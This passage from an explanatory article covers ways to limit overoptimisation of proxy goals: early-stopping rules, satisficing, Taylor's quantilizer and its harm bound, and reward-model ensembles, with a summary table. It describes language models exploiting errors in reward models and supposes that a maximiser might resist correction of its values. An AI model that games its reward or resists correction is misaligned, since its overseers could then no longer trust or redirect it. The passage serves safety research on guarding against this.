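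They tested the rule in small simulated worlds, such as a grid in which an agent looks for an exit. True reward eventually fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments without the rule, and in none with it. But stopping early lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the kind and size of world. The rule stops as soon as any true reward within the angle θ could fall, even if nearly all the others would still be rising, so the researchers recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall is essential. They also point out that the rule may give no protection if the real error is larger than θ.

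### Aiming for "good enough"

In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon used the word *satisficing* to describe how people look for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. For a partial target, this means setting a level and stopping once it is reached. Under England's waiting-time target, for example, a hospital gained nothing by cutting a two-hour wait to one hour.

If the website starts at (1, 1, 7, 7) and stops when revenue and engagement quality add up to 10, it ends at the best outcome. If the designers choose 8 or 12 instead, overall value is 19.66 or 19.48. So they need only a rough idea of how much is enough.

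This assumes that the site takes no more from the other goals than it needs. A total of 10 leaves room for waste, since (5, 5, 0, 0) meets the target as well as (5, 5, 5, 5) does. The overall value of (5, 5, 0, 0) is only 10, less than the 14.14 the site would reach by maximising revenue and engagement. Maximising at least gives the site a reason to use the resources it takes from the neglected goals.

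MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of work by the computer scientist Jessica Taylor, whom the institute employed, also warns that an agent that only has to do well enough might build or hire a maximiser. Maximising is a very effective way to reach a threshold. A manager who needs a certain level of sales might similarly hand the job to an agency on full commission.

### Choosing at random among the best few per cent

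Taylor's *quantilizer* is a more exact form of satisficing. It starts with a list of actions and a probability for each, such as how likely a person is to take it. It ranks the actions by their score on the target, then picks one at random from the top fraction q (the top tenth if q = 0.1), in proportion to the original probabilities.

Taylor's bound on the harm takes a few lines to derive. Let γ(a) be the original probability of action a, and c(a) ≥ 0 the harm it does.

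1. Actions outside the top fraction q have no chance of being picked.
2. The actions inside it have a total original probability of q, so each now has a probability of γ(a)/q.
3. No action is therefore more than 1/q times as likely as before.
4. The expected harm is the sum of each action's probability times its harm, so it is at most 1/q times the original expected harm.

Suppose the plan with the highest score is ruinous, and people would adopt it one time in a million. A maximiser would adopt it every time, while a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would adopt it at most one time in 10,000. This limit holds even if nobody knows which plan is ruinous or why.

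MIRI reports that quantilizing gets the highest average score of any strategy that keeps harm within a set multiple of the usual level. If harm must stay within ten times the usual level, whichever actions turn out to be harmful, an agent can't take any action more than ten times as often as people do, because that action might be the only harmful one. A quantilizer takes the top-scoring actions as often as this limit allows. It can also avoid hiring a maximiser if people rarely hire one.

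Quantilizing lowers the average score on the targeted goals. In the earlier example of a department that hires from 1,000 applicants, the best applicant on the targeted pair of goals scores 4.58 on average, while one picked at random from the top ten scores about 3.7. If the neglected goals are unrelated to the targeted ones, accepting this lower score does nothing to improve them. Quantilizing is worthwhile when the highest scores are likely to come from something harmful or from errors in the measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang advise accepting a large share of the options when errors have heavy tails, for similar reasons.

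The protection depends on ordinary behaviour being fairly safe. If people would choose something ruinous once in a thousand times, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might do so once in ten. *when to use quantilization* gives a reason to expect ordinary behaviour to be fairly safe in the ways that matter. A teacher who writes down an objective may forget to mention some failures, but she shouldn't leave out mistakes she often makes herself. A committee that draws lots among the top tenth of grant proposals works much like a quantilizer, but applicants can change how they write in response. Once they all write for the score, ordinary proposals may be more harmful than before, and limiting the harm to a multiple of theirs may no longer offer much protection.

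Repeated choices also weaken the bound. Suppose a disaster requires six decisions in a row, and people make each one a tenth of the time, so they make all six once in a million times. If each of those decisions scores in the top tenth, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 that chooses each step separately will make all six every time. If it picks from the top tenth of complete plans instead, the risk is at most one in 100,000. Taylor also found that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected scores.

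*Quantilization*, an entry in an online glossary, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build. Cross and colleagues nevertheless see their theorems as a reason to develop such systems. They argue that people could find it easier to redirect such a system after discovering a mistake in its values, whereas a maximiser might try to get round the correction.

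### Using several proxies at once

If the problem is errors in a single measure, developers can train several measures and compare them. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with five small reward models instead of one. All five learned from the same comparisons and differed only in their random starting values and the order of the data. A larger reward model again stood in for human judgement. In some experiments, they deliberately mislabelled 25 per cent of the comparisons, because human raters disagree at about that rate.

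The five scores were combined by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. Suppose one of three models is badly wrong about answer A. The penalty in the last column is half the variance of the scores.

| Answer | Scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 3, 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 4, 5, 5 | 4.67 | 4 | 4.56 |

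The average favours A because of the one mistaken score. The other two methods favour B.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, quality never declined under the lowest score or the penalty, but it declined under the average when the data contained mislabelled comparisons. Final quality was up to about 30 per cent higher than with a single reward model, and up to about 75 per cent higher with the mislabelled data. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods reduced the decline but didn't end it. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the original model ended it without noticeably lowering quality. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which made the answers considerably worse.

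Later tests were less encouraging. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that language models still exploited errors that every reward model in the group made. Models with more in common are more likely to share mistakes, so groups did better when their members had gone through separate pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, than when they differed only in the last stage.

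Running several large models is also expensive. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) looks for a way to estimate a single reward model's uncertainty without comparing it with a group. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews cheaper groups, including some whose members share most of their parts, though sharing also makes the members more alike. Another method averages the members' parameters to make one model.

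None of this protects a goal that every proxy leaves out. A department could use the lowest publication count from five databases to guard against errors in any of them, but none of them would measure teaching. Neth makes the same objection to sets of proxies in general. If the proxies cover different goals, using the lowest score protects each goal, because the optimiser can't raise that score by improving one goal at the expense of the rest. On the website, maximising the lowest of the four goals leads to (5, 5, 5, 5), but the designers would have to measure all four and put them on a common scale.

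The table sets out what each remedy requires.

| Remedy | Measuring the remainder | Knowing the direction of overall value | Control over the optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the remainder fixed | Yes, unless a general limit on side effects works | No | It must leave everything else unchanged |
| Set minimum levels | Only whether each goal is above its floor | No, but somebody must choose sensible floors | It must respect the floors |
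| Change the target by sensitivity | Yes, for any goal that might enter the target | Yes, for a change in each goal | It must accept new targets, move slowly and not waste resources |
| Stop when overall value falls | No | Yes, promptly and with the cause | It must stop when told |
| Stop at a set angle of error | No, if somebody can observe how far behaviour has changed | No, but somebody must know the proxy's largest possible error | It must stop when told |
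| Aim for "good enough" | No | Only roughly how much is enough | It must stop at the set level and not waste resources |
| Choose at random among the best few per cent | No | No, but ordinary behaviour must be fairly safe | It must choose at random from the list |
| Use several proxies | Only if the proxies are meant to cover it | No | It must pursue the combined score |
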